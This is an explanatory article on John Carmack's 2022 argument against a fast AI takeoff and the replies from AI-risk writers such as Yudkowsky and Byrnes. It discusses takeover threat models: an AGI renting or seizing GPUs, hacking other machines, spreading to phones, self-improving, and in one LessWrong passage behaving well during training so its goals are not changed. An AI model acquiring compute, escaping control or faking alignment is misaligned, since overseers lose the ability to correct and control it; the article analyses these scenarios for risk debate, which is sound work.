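# John Carmack's case against a fast AI takeoff: the 2022 Lex Fridman interview and the replies to it

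## The interview, Carmack's AGI project and the meaning of "fast takeoff"

John Carmack is an American programmer who became famous for the video games Doom and Quake and has worked on artificial intelligence since about 2020. In August 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the first signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would more likely than not appear by about 2030. AGI means AI that can learn and do the range of intellectual work a person can. He also said he did not believe in a "fast takeoff", a jump from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond people within hours, weeks or months. He thought the world would have time to react to AGI because chips are scarce, data centers take years to build, and networks have hard limits. Writers on AI risk objected, and the disagreement bears on how much warning people would get before AI outgrew their control.

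### From games to AGI

Carmack co-founded the game studio id Software and was its lead programmer on Wolfenstein 3D, Doom and Quake. He later founded Armadillo Aerospace, which tried to build suborbital spacecraft for tourists, and then became chief technology officer of Oculus, the virtual-reality company that Facebook (now Meta) bought in 2014 for $2 billion. He gave up that post at the end of 2019 to work on AGI and stayed on as a consultant, according to The Decoder's *John Carmack's general artificial intelligence startup gets $20 million*.

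Carmack came to AI late. When Fridman first invited him onto the show, about four years before the interview, he replied that he knew nothing about modern AI. Sam Altman later tried to recruit him to OpenAI, an AI laboratory. Carmack thought Altman wanted him mostly for systems optimization, which means making software run faster on given hardware. By then he had written simple neural networks from scratch in C to make sure he understood backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. He asked Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, for a reading list. Sutskever gave him a binder of papers and said that anyone who really understood them would know about 80% of what most researchers in the field work on. Carmack read them all several times and started running his own experiments.

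Carmack also considered working on cheap nuclear fission instead of AGI. He thought fission, like the rocket business before SpaceX, was expensive for reasons that had little to do with physics. But a fission company would involve politics, sizeable teams and a kind of coordination work he disliked. He saw AGI as "the highest leverage moment for potentially a single individual", possibly in history.

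Fridman's interview with Carmack came out on 4 August 2022 as episode 309 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *John Carmack*. It ran for more than five hours, the show's longest episode up to then, with about 47 minutes on AGI according to the chapter list. That same week, Carmack had signed a term sheet, a preliminary agreement, for a $20 million investment in his AGI startup, Keen Technologies. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Daniel Gross, a co-founder of the startup Cue, led the round, as Dallas Innovates reported in *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022). Patrick Collison of Stripe, Tobi Lütke of Shopify, and the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Capital Factory also invested.

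Carmack wrote on Twitter that he could have covered the $20 million himself. He had worked for two years in what he called the manner of a Victorian gentleman scientist, and had noticed that someone who can easily spend a million dollars a year tends to drift from one interest to another. He had already bought a $250,000 computer, partly so that he would feel ashamed when it sat idle. Taking investors' money put more pressure on him to stay focused, because he has, in his words, "an overactive sense of responsibility about other people's money". He told them that Keen was a long-term bet with a low probability of success. At first he kept about a fifth of his time for Meta, but he left the company in December 2022 to work only on AGI.

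### A few missing ideas

Carmack's practical version of AGI is a "universal remote worker", a system that can do anything a person does through a computer and needs no robot body. He pictured a customer ordering five of them from a website and meeting them on Zoom that day. He had spent a career building simulated worlds, and he thought a simulation could teach most of what the real environment does, while training at the pace of physical objects would be "an enormous handicap". He still wanted the system to run in real time, at about 30 frames a second, so that people could talk to it and teach it.

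Carmack said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the AI of 2022 fell short of this because it was "not a being". It turned inputs into outputs but did not keep learning from its life as an animal does. His example was Gato, a single network from Google's laboratory DeepMind that could play Atari games and do many other tasks. Gato had learned to play by imitating other programs, each of which had a scoring rule that engineers had written by hand for one game. Carmack thought such narrow AI would create trillions of dollars of value and master almost anything for which somebody could write a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong an output is. But a strategy meeting has no such formula, so he thought the system would need a more general reward that produces curiosity and goals, though he had no firm view of what that reward would be.

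Carmack bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, each of which would probably fit on the back of an envelope. He thought the finished program would likely be tens of thousands of lines of code rather than millions, so one person could write it, unlike a web browser or an operating system. He also expected that people would later find clear forerunners of every missing idea in the existing literature, some of it from the 1990s or earlier, when researchers dropped good ideas because they could only test them on tiny networks.

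Carmack presented this as a bet. He didn't explain how he arrived at the number six, and nobody can know in advance how many insights will be needed. The claim about code is also narrower than it may sound, since a short program can need an enormous machine. Carmack's handful of ideas would work only with large numbers of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and a great deal of data. This combination of a few simple ideas and a lot of hardware matters for everything he said about takeoff.

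### The forecast and the toddler test

Carmack gave his forecast twice on the Lex Fridman Podcast, with different numbers. While arguing that robotaxis would be common in big cities by 2030, he said there was a 50% chance of "signs of life of AGI" within eight more years. Minutes later, when discussing AGI itself, he said he had given 50% for 2030 a couple of years before and might now be at 55 or 60%, because he had "a little sense of acceleration". He added that ten years earlier the median expert would have said 50 to 70 years, and some would have said centuries or never, but that these estimates had been coming down.

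Carmack's forecast was about a first appearance somewhere in the world, not about a finished product or about Keen, whose own chances he rated as low. Dallas Innovates reported that he believed AGI was probably less than a decade from the market. That is a much stronger claim, although he also told Fridman that AGI might arrive within a decade.

Carmack used "signs of life" to mean a system something like a toddler with a learning disability, one that can interact with a favorite TV show or video game and that people can train "in some appreciably human-like way". This standard demands little ability, so a system slower than most children could pass, but it does require general, human-like learning. A program that beats every human at Go would fail if it learned Go from millions of games against itself and could learn nothing else the same way.

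Carmack thought that once such a system existed, the rest would be "a done deal", because its teachers would have options they don't have with a child. They could save a copy before a lesson and go back to it if the lesson did harm. They could also give two copies different lessons and keep whichever turned out better, which programmers call A/B testing. By repeating this, a large team of engineers, cognitive scientists and child development specialists could find what he called a golden path through a curriculum, which every later copy could follow.

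The argument is plausible, but it assumes that nothing limits how far the toddler can develop. A learner could pass the test and then stall at the level of a six-year-old because one of the six insights was still missing. Carmack also didn't estimate how long the schooling would take. Rollbacks and parallel trials, if anything, should make it faster than a childhood, so his belief in a gradual takeoff has to rest on the hardware instead.

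### What "fast takeoff" means

Carmack did not define "fast takeoff" in the interview, but he described a story in which AI goes "boom" and takes over the world. The best-known source of that story is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky expected a sudden increase in capability inside a single project, on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", which would leave one AI far smarter than anything else. He called this "FOOM". *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay on the idea, describes the typical version as a "brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team with very little computing power. Carmack agreed that a few people with a few ideas might be enough, but he did not believe they could do it with so little computing power.

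In a fast takeoff, progress would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better, and the next AI does that research better still. In Yudkowsky and Hanson's 2008 debate, *What Core Argument?*, Yudkowsky held that an AI would reach this point by the time it could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and would then improve until it neared the limits of its current hardware. The result would be superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

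The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question of speed into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence and $dI/dt$ is the rate at which it changes. $O$ is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort that the system's builders, the rest of the world and the system itself put into improving it. $R$ is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. When $R$ is high, a lot of effort produces only a small gain.

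If the AI does nearly all the work of improving itself, effort grows in proportion to intelligence, so $O = cI$ for some constant $c$. The speed of takeoff still depends on $R$. If $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles every $(R \ln 2)/c$ units of time, which could be a week or a decade. If every gain makes the next one easier, say $R = k/I$, then $dI/dt = (c/k)I^2$ and intelligence becomes infinite in finite time, though in reality something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips, would stop it first. If every gain makes the next one proportionally harder, so that $R = kI$, then $dI/dt = c/k$ and intelligence grows linearly, with no explosion, even though the AI is doing its own research.

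Bostrom gave no measurable definition of intelligence, so nobody can put numbers into the formula, but it is useful for identifying where people disagree. He suggested that recalcitrance might be low around the human level, partly because a new AI could quickly read the internet or run on much more hardware. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of that chapter, objected that developers would already have used such easy gains on the way to human level. The case for a fast takeoff would then depend on $O$, and a single project would need to grow until its own efforts rivaled the useful contributions of everyone else in the world. Another participant thought the ability to use the internet and extra hardware might jump sharply, since a system slightly below human level might not be able to read, but conceded that somebody would then have to explain the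 jump.

People also disagree about how fast a "fast" takeoff is. Bostrom's categories, as AI Impacts lists them, are minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow. Yudkowsky cared less about the exact timescale than his critics sometimes suggest. In the 2008 debate he wrote that a FOOM lasting two years "will still carry the weight of the argument". His opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of, which makes secrecy about as important to his view as speed.

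Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that needs no measure of intelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3%, closer to the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. So even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would be an economic upheaval, though everybody could see it coming. Yudkowsky disliked the test, and in their 2021 exchange he said he expected growth of around 5% a year right up to the moment when an AI killed everyone, with no boom beforehand as a warning.

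Tom Davidson, who built a model of takeoff around computing power, measured takeoff by jobs instead. He predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still deadly. Carmack ruled out a takeover "in an instant", and Davidson's timeline of about four years is consistent with that. Four years is also about the time it takes to plan and build a couple of generations of data centers, so whether Carmack's picture or Davidson's is the reassuring one depends heavily on the pace of construction.

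## Carmack's argument: hardware, networks and time to prepare

Carmack told Fridman that AI safety work was premature because he did not expect a fast takeoff, and Fridman asked whether a deep intuition lay behind that. Carmack answered with practical problems familiar to anyone who has run a large computer system. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he got through most of them in about two minutes, and the last came up when Fridman pushed back. In their strongest form they make an argument of five steps:

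1. The first AGI will need thousands of GPUs, and nobody can rent that many at will. Carmack said that even one thousand-GPU system was hard to get from a cloud provider in 2022, and an AI trying to multiply would need hundreds of them.
2. More capacity means new data centers, which take years to build and often go wrong. Carmack had heard people complain about a network that somebody had wired "all wrong", so that engineers spent a month unwiring and rewiring it.
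3. An AI could not seize other people's computers in an instant. To reach another machine over the internet, a program usually opens a connection under a protocol called TCP, and it can open only so many per second "no matter how smart you are". Carmack thought this would hold even for an AI with perfect hacking ability.
4. Even with access to all those computers, the AI could not simply move onto them, because its builders will have designed it around one particular chip and one particular interconnect, the links that carry data between chips.
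5. Nor could it spread itself over the world's smartphones, because the connections between phones are too slow for a million of them to think as one machine in real time.

An AI that could not rent more GPUs might wait for new ones, steal someone else's or use another kind of hardware. Carmack argued that each option would be slow or useless. If he was right, the number of AGIs could grow only as fast as people built data centers for them, and everyone could see the construction. The argument assumes that AGIs will continue to need about as much hardware as the first one did.

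Carmack's point about connections is the narrowest step in his argument, because it rules out an instant takeover but not one that takes a week. Two machines exchange three short messages to open a TCP connection, which takes a fraction of a second over long distances, and every open connection uses some memory at both ends. But a program can open many connections at once, and Carmack gave no figure for the limit.

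### Computation, memory and bandwidth

Carmack thought that every large machine since the earliest supercomputers had needed a balance of computation, memory to store the data, and bandwidth to move it. He said that adding computation was "usually the easy part". *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 20 years the peak computing speed of server hardware rose by a factor of about 60,000, while memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 100 and interconnect bandwidth by a factor of only 30. Chips therefore spend much of their time waiting for data, and adding more chips in distant places mostly adds computation, which is already in surplus.

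A neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest design, the chips have to read every weight each time the network produces an output. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If each synapse needed a weight of two bytes, the weights would fill 200 terabytes. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, holds 80 gigabytes and can read 2 terabytes a second (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). Storing the weights would take 2,500 A100s, and reading them all 30 times a second, the pace at which Carmack wanted his system to run, would take 3,000.

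That agrees with Carmack's "thousands of GPUs", which he stated as a belief without showing a calculation. But he thought AGI would need a smaller network than the brain's. Engineers could already reproduce some of the brain's sensory processing with fewer weights. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, published a few months after the podcast, he called the brain-sized estimate "extremely pessimistic", because brains are slow and sloppy and do many unimportant things. If a tenth of the weights were enough, the same arithmetic would give 300 GPUs.

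A network this large has to run on many chips, so engineers split it into pieces. The chips have to exchange results many times before the network produces a single output. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) notes that the delay and capacity of the links between chips then start to dominate performance. Engineers choose the pieces to suit the memory of a particular chip and the speed of particular links.

Patel and Singh's figures show how much the choice of chip matters. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Chips from the company Groq hold about 0.23 gigabytes each, so a model of the same size needs about 576 of them, in nine racks. Chips of a similar design can also run slower than their ratings suggest. AMD's MI300X has a higher rated speed than the H100, but in an independent test it ran slower because its software was less mature,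 and it reached only 620 of its advertised 1,307 trillion operations a second. An AI that moved to unfamiliar hardware would face the same problems. Still, losing half its speed would not stop it, so a mismatch between chips is a weaker barrier than slow links between them.

### A million smartphones

Fridman imagined computing power spreading into refrigerators and billions of smartphones, until AGI code could run across all of it and nobody needed to book GPUs. Carmack replied that putting a real problem on an abstract machine like that "has not worked out well in practice". He said a million phones on 5G might run the AGI at a thousandth of the speed of a thousand GPUs in a warehouse.

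The phones would have plenty of memory bandwidth. Patel and Singh put a flagship phone's bandwidth at 0.077 terabytes a second, so a million phones could read 77,000 terabytes a second, compared with 2,000 for a thousand A100s. The problem is the slow links between phones. A very good 5G connection carries about one gigabit a second, roughly 14,000 times less than the 1.8 terabytes a second that one of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs can exchange with its neighbors.

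Delay is a problem too. If a network has 100 layers, each needing the results of the one before, and the phones take 20 milliseconds to pass those results on, one output would take two seconds. A system running at 30 frames a second has about 33 milliseconds for each frame, so the phones would be 60 times too slow even if the messages were tiny. Carmack's factor of a thousand was a reasonable round guess.

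A system running at a thousandth of real-time speed would take about 2.7 years to do a day of thinking, nearly six weeks to get through an hour-long meeting, and 19 years to do a week of planning. Carmack granted that it would be an AGI, but one working at "a snail's pace", and he wasn't worried about it.

### 128 copies at $1,000 an hour

Carmack expected the first machine to run a "clan" of about 128 AGIs at the same time. Once a chip has read a weight from memory, it can use that weight for many copies before it reads the next one. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) gives the approximate time for each half of the work, when $B$ copies share a network of $P$ weights that take $b$ bytes each:

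$$t_{\text{read}} = \frac{bP}{\beta}, \qquad t_{\text{compute}} = \frac{2BP}{F}$$

Here $\beta$ is the memory bandwidth and $F$ is the number of operations the hardware can do per second. The reading time is the same for one copy as for a hundred. Extra copies therefore cost very little time until the computing time catches up, which happens at

$$B_{\star} = \frac{bF}{2\beta}$$

$B_{\star}$ does not depend on the size of the network. An A100 does 312 trillion operations a second and reads 2 trillion bytes a second, so with two-byte weights $B_{\star}$ is 156. Carmack did not explain where his 128 came from, but it is the nearest power of two below 156.

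The saving depends on the copies sharing their weights. Carmack suggested that the copies might all learn in parallel or talk to many people at once. If each copy changed its own weights as it learned, the chips would have to read every copy's weights separately and the saving would disappear. Each copy also needs its own memory for what it has seen so far. In an example from *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), this memory takes up 3 terabytes for 512 texts in progress, three times as much as the model's weights.

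On these numbers, the first laboratory to build an AGI would gain the equivalent of a small department. At 3,000 GPUs for every 128 copies, a million copies would need about 23 million GPUs. Carmack didn't make this calculation, but it supports his case better than the difficulty of renting GPUs in 2022, because it would hold even if the laboratory could buy every GPU for sale.

Carmack guessed that the service might cost $1,000 an hour at first, but didn't make clear whether he meant one copy or the whole group of 128. He said only a business would pay that much, for help with a strategic decision or something else very important. That suggests he meant one copy, since $1,000 for the group would be less than $8 a copy. He was "completely confident" that AGI would become another thousand times cheaper to run over the next couple of decades, as engineers improved chip packaging and made trade-offs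 that suit this kind of calculation. At $1 an hour, he said, he would want an "entourage" of AIs to follow him around and help with everything.

A thousandfold improvement in 20 years means the price halves about every two years. After ten years, an hour of AGI would still cost about $30. For most of its first decade, AGI would therefore be more expensive than many of the people it could replace. This would slow its spread through the economy even if nobody tried to restrain it.

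### From animals to people

Carmack also had a reason to expect gradual progress that did not depend on hardware. He thought animal intelligence was closer to human intelligence "than a lot of people like to think". In his view, the gap looks bigger than it is because of culture and "modalities of IO", the channels through which a mind takes in and gives out information. A pig can't talk, so people underestimate what it understands. Carmack had suggested to Elon Musk that Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, give its pig a human voice box and let it start learning words.

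Carmack thought brains had developed along a "smooth spectrum", partly by scaling up the cortex, and he expected AI to develop similarly. People would first see systems that credibly behaved like animals, then one like a toddler, which he called signs of life, and later one like an adult worker. Dallas Innovates quoted him as saying that no AI yet acted like a mouse or a cat, so by his account nearly all of these stages still lay ahead in early 2023.

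If Carmack was right about the spectrum, people would have several chances to notice what was coming. But the spectrum doesn't determine how long each stage would last, and the last one could be short if an animal mind is already close to a human one. His argument about timing therefore depended on the data centers.

### The thumb drive

Carmack conceded that the entire code for an AGI would "easily fit on a thumb drive" and that anyone could steal it. He estimated that the code would be tens of thousands of lines long. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines take up 2 megabytes.

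He later defended the estimate with an argument from biology. A person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he put the brain's share at about 40 megabytes. The instructions for an intelligent brain can therefore be short, even though the brain has about 86 billion neurons. He also called AGI "a simple program exploited at massive scale" and pointed out that the core code of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is thousands of lines long, not counting the large software frameworks beneath it.

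Carmack thought a thief who stole the simple program would still have to build the right data center and then give the system "the right kind of life experience curriculum" before it was worth anything. This is a good answer to the worry about a lone thief, but a government or a large company might already own a suitable data center and would only have to provide the training. Someone who also copied the trained weights could skip the training, a case Carmack did not discuss. The hardware barrier would also weaken with time, since he expected sufficient hardware to be "reasonably commonly available" within a decade.

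### Why he thought safety work could wait

Carmack said he stayed away from discussions of AI ethics and safety, which he thought attracted people who enjoy thinking about impractical things. He worried more that people would become too emotionally invested in the limited AIs that come before AGI.

Carmack argues that the first AGI will be slow to multiply, expensive to run and no more capable than a small child. He concludes that people will have time to study a real system before any AI could threaten the world. "We actually will have time to have these debates," he said, "when we know the shape of what we're debating." He also believed that a handful of key insights were still missing, which supports having the debates later, since nobody can test a safety method on a design that nobody has thought of yet.

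Carmack's conclusion that safety work can wait follows from a slow takeoff only if the work takes less time than the takeoff, and he estimated neither duration. He did acknowledge that some people want to start early on principle, because society is slow to reach consensus about such things or even to come up with ideas. "And maybe that's true," he said. This is a large concession, because the few years it takes to build data centers would not be enough time to prepare if reaching agreement took ten.

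Carmack still would not put his own money into safety work, because he did not think it was "a problem yet". He wanted people to start talking seriously about safety and ethics once there was an AI equivalent of a learning-disabled toddler, "but probably not before then".

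## How AI-risk writers answered

Some people worried about AI risk had hoped to interest Carmack in the problem well before the Fridman interview. When he announced in 2019 that he would work on AGI, readers discussed the news on LessWrong, an online forum with much of the writing on AI risk. In *[Link] John Carmack working on AGI*, one reader proposed sending him some posts on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend.

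None of the best-known writers on AI risk seems to have published a detailed reply to the interview. The most direct answer came in 2022 from LessWrong commenters, who cited Carmack as a cautionary tale in a thread about whether AI safety needed a public face. One comment warned that trying to recruit him to safety work might only interest him enough to start an AGI company. Another pointed out that Altman's attempt to hire him for OpenAI had already had roughly that effect.

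### Objections on LessWrong

A commenter who had followed the interview thought Carmack was well informed, reasonable and likely to change course if his view of the situation changed. But Carmack had given no timescale or probability for a "fast takeoff". He clearly found a two-week takeoff implausible, but he might have thought a two-year takeoff quite possible.

The delays Carmack describes come from building data centers, so they count much more against a takeoff of weeks than against one of a few years. In 2008, Yudkowsky had already accepted that a fast takeoff, or "FOOM", might last two years. The two men could therefore agree about the speed and disagree only about whether two years is long enough to prepare. Another defender of the older arguments for AI risk has written that the difference between a week and a year hardly matters, but that the situation would look very different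 if AI stayed within the human range of ability for five years or more.

The commenter accepted that an AGI would struggle to copy itself onto unfamiliar hardware, but thought it could instead write or train other systems for that hardware. A million phones can't run one huge network in real time, but each can run a small program of its own, such as a hacking tool. The commenter's objection is weaker for a full successor, because the AGI would need enough computing power to train one and would face its own alignment problem, since the successor might not share its aims. The commenter also conceded that if progress is smooth, the first AGI probably won't be able to do any of this. It might have to wait, perhaps by behaving during training in a way that kept training from changing its goals.

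Carmack's own forecast gave the commenter a reason to doubt that progress would be smooth. If AGI needs only a few key insights, a system with all but one of them might be unimpressive, and its abilities could jump soon after someone found the last one. Carmack described a smooth spectrum from animals to people, which suggests that he expected each insight to bring a visible improvement. That's possible, but his argument doesn't guarantee it.

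The commenter also thought Carmack was overconfident that safety would be easy once people knew what AGI looked like. Engineers have only ever made narrow systems safe, so they have never had to give a general system exactly the goal they intend. An AGI that keeps learning new skills could carry a slightly wrong goal into situations that nobody tested. Carmack's method of saving copies and rerunning lessons would help with faults that the teachers can see, but less with a fault that appears only once the system is more capable than they are. Still, the lack of a precedent doesn't show that ordinary engineering will fail, and engineers would learn a lot from experiments on a toddler-level system that they can't learn without one.

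Another participant answered that safety researchers should update toward Carmack, rather than the reverse. Carmack was betting on a more brain-like design. The participant wrote that if he produced a child-level AGI raised in virtual reality within five years (August 2027, counting from the interview), the safety community should throw out most of its work and focus on making such systems safe. This advice depends on a success that Carmack rated as unlikely, so it was a weak reason to drop other work in 2022. But a simulated world would still be a good place to test an AGI. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a LessWrong essay close to Carmack's position on takeoff, also presents simulation as the main hope for alignment, and compares it to the way nuclear weapons are now tested on computers.

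### Better software on the same chips

Carmack's five steps all concern an AI that tries to get more computers. None of them deals with recursive self-improvement, which could get more out of the computers the AI already has. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives a rough limit on an AI's intelligence that makes the gap easy to see. With simpler symbols, it is

$$I \lesssim e \times h \times m$$

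where $e$ is the intelligence that the software gets from each operation, $h$ is the number of operations a dollar buys, and $m$ is the money available. (The essay applies a similar limit to energy.) Carmack gave reasons why $h$ and $m$ can't grow quickly, but those reasons put no limit on $e$. Suppose 3,000 GPUs run his clan of 128 AGIs, and better software then makes each copy a thousand times cheaper to run. The same 3,000 GPUs could run 128,000 copies, without anyone building or renting anything.

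Carmack expected AGI to become a thousand times cheaper over a couple of decades, partly through better chips. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so efficiency would have to double about every five weeks to achieve it in one year through software alone. The dispute is therefore about whether AGIs working on their own software could sustain that pace.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives a reason to think they couldn't, which Carmack could have used. An AI that invents a better design for itself still has to train the new version. Suppose that training a human-level AI takes $C$ operations and that each further level takes ten times as many as the one before. With $N$ GPUs doing $F$ operations a second each, the training run for the $k$-th level above human takes

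$$t_k = \frac{10^k C}{N F}$$

The essay assumes a world total of a million high-end GPUs, each doing $10^{15}$ operations a second, and puts $C$ between $10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$. If $C$ is $10^{26}$, the first level above human takes more than 11 days, even if the AI controls all of those GPUs. If $C$ is $10^{24}$, the first level takes under three hours, the second about 28 hours, and the third more than 11 days.

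An AI could not easily get all those GPUs. The essay estimates that only about a tenth of them were available to rent, and that renting every flagship GPU would have cost over $20 million a day. The chips would also be in different buildings, and if training across slow links worked badly, each run would take 10 to 100 times longer. At the high end of the estimate, the first step above human level would then take four months to three years. These GPU counts date from the time of GPT-4, and ten times as many chips would cut the times above to a tenth.

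The calculation also assumes that better software won't greatly reduce $C$. The essay argues that a radically better method probably doesn't exist, because evolution and human researchers both arrived at neural networks. It uses Carmack as an example. Programmers like him quickly reached the limits of each new generation of game hardware, and even the cleverest engineer is unlikely to get a modern game engine running on a 1970s Atari. But game programmers had a fixed machine and knew what they wanted it to do. The essay itself says that a young field starts far from its limits, and nobody knows how far AI still has to go.

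### Byrnes and the gaming GPU

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on "brain-like AGI", makes the most detailed case for a takeoff that data centers would not slow down. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. He points out that the design of the human brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and that the same design allowed humans to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes is arguing against the common view among AI researchers and doesn't mention Carmack, who made a similar argument from DNA for a simple program. But Carmack expected that program to run at massive scale, which Byrnes thinks is unnecessary.

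In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card of the time, could run at human speed an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate assumes about three years of work on efficiency after the method for building AGI becomes widely known, so it doesn't apply to the first AGI.

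The calculation starts from the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes estimated that between 10 and 100 trillion signals cross them every second and that a chip could do the work of each signal in one operation. That gives at most $10^{14}$ operations a second, and the RTX 4090 does about $0.83 \times 10^{14}$. He thought the true requirement was much lower, perhaps 100 times lower, because engineers could run the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. In a later update he compared this with emulating the Super Nintendo, which ran at about 3 megahertz. Emulating it perfectly took a PC a thousand times faster, but rougher emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The comparison makes a large saving plausible, but Byrnes said he was stating the factor of 100 "without justification".

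The biggest difference between Byrnes's estimate and Carmack's is memory. Byrnes thought an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes, 20,000 times less than the 200 terabytes needed for a brain-sized network, because many synapses hold the same information. For example, each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn separately how to detect edges, while a computer could store the method once. The RTX 4090 can read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

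In 2024 Byrnes raised the figure to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so holding that much would take five of them, but Byrnes kept his main estimate.

If Byrnes is right, controlling AGI would be very hard. He cited a figure of 130,000 RTX 4090s sold, apparently mostly to people with gaming PCs. Carmack's clan would need about 23 GPUs per copy, so the two estimates are not so far apart on how many AGIs a given stock of chips could run. They differ much more on the smallest useful machine, since a thief would need a data center by Carmack's estimate but only a desktop computer by Byrnes's.

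### From irrelevant to superintelligent in two years

*Foom & Doom 1* extends the estimate from running an AGI to training one from scratch. Byrnes expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that companies used for large language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so by his estimate a brain-like AGI would take about $2 \times 10^{22}$. He imagines researchers training it on about ten H100s in a couple of weeks. At $10^{15}$ operations a second each, ten chips would need about 23 days, which roughly agrees with his figure.

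Byrnes also thinks that once a brain-like system does anything that seems impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts millions of person-years of research between those points. Byrnes expects the move from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence to take zero to two calendar years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps in the same week.

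Byrnes's scenario does not require recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's formula, most people who predict a fast takeoff expect optimization power to grow enormously as AIs join the research, whereas Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once somebody finds the right method. An AI that could do excellent AI research would speed up the transition further, but he thinks the dangerous part would already be over by then. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. After the long work of getting such a program to the level of a skilled human, it takes very little more to get it far above any human.

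Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a slow takeoff to name a bottleneck that lets an AI do impressive things but keeps it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Carmack named one, the supply of data centers, but it would slow takeoff only if AGI needs a lot of hardware. If it doesn't, Carmack's view points toward Byrnes's conclusion, since Carmack called the rest "a done deal" once a toddler-like system existed.

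Byrnes argues that such a takeoff would also give little warning. Carmack imagined businesses hiring AGI for $1,000 an hour long before it became dangerous. Byrnes doubts that anyone would sell the new kind of AI before it became superintelligent, because its makers would not need revenue to pay for huge computers and would rather spend their time improving it. He therefore wants people to prepare while the method still looks like an obscure academic subject. Carmack wanted to wait until people knew roughly what they were debating, but Byrnes answers that researchers can already study brains.

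Byrnes assumes, without trying to prove it, that language models will never become superintelligent, a premise that separates him from most of the field. He estimates that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says "who knows". In July 2026 he added a note about the popular view that language models improve through a long series of better algorithms, worth many orders of magnitude over the years. He considers this view somewhat misleading and thinks that whatever is true in it comes from the models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computation. He doesn't expect a brain-like AGI to progress as gradually, because it would not share that dependence.

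### Why one GPU may not be enough

The main technical objection to Byrnes's estimate is that GPUs are badly suited to brain-like computation. A GPU reaches its rated speed when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers. Most possible connections between neurons in the brain don't exist, so a GPU would spend much of its time multiplying by zero. One commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimated that running a brain model this way would take $10^{17}$ operations a second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. Just reading the synapses from memory would take 100 RTX 4090s.

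Byrnes replied that he estimated the brain's language areas do about ten times as many operations to think a thought as GPT-3 does for comparable work, so the brain's sparse design doesn't seem to save computation. The commenter recalculated and found the two roughly equal, though the problem of slow memory remains.

In the same discussion, a computer engineer who works on AI chips estimated that 17 H100s could do the brain's arithmetic, but that its weights would take up 68 terabytes. A machine with enough memory would need about 960 A100s, costing $24 million at $25,000 each. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computing, had also argued that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required. Byrnes lowered his probabilities somewhat after reading Cannell's criticism.

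These estimates are close to the thousand-GPU system that Carmack said was hard to get in 2022. His company, Keen, had $20 million, which would buy 800 GPUs at $25,000 each and leave nothing for salaries or electricity. If Carmack hoped Keen would reach signs of life, he must have expected to need less hardware than a full-sized brain would require, or to raise more money. Byrnes thinks a startup or a university group could well find the new method and would then try to reach human level on whatever computers it had.

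Byrnes's own biggest doubt is that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. The first AGI would then need an enormous machine, as Carmack predicted.

### Would a new method work all at once?

A long reply to *Foom & Doom 1* objects that the takeoff Byrnes describes is too sudden. People usually get a poor version of a technology before a good one, and the commenter expects the same here. Researchers might combine an early brain-like system with language models, which would make the change more gradual. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody with a much bigger cluster would probably have trained a system that could automate large parts of AI research.

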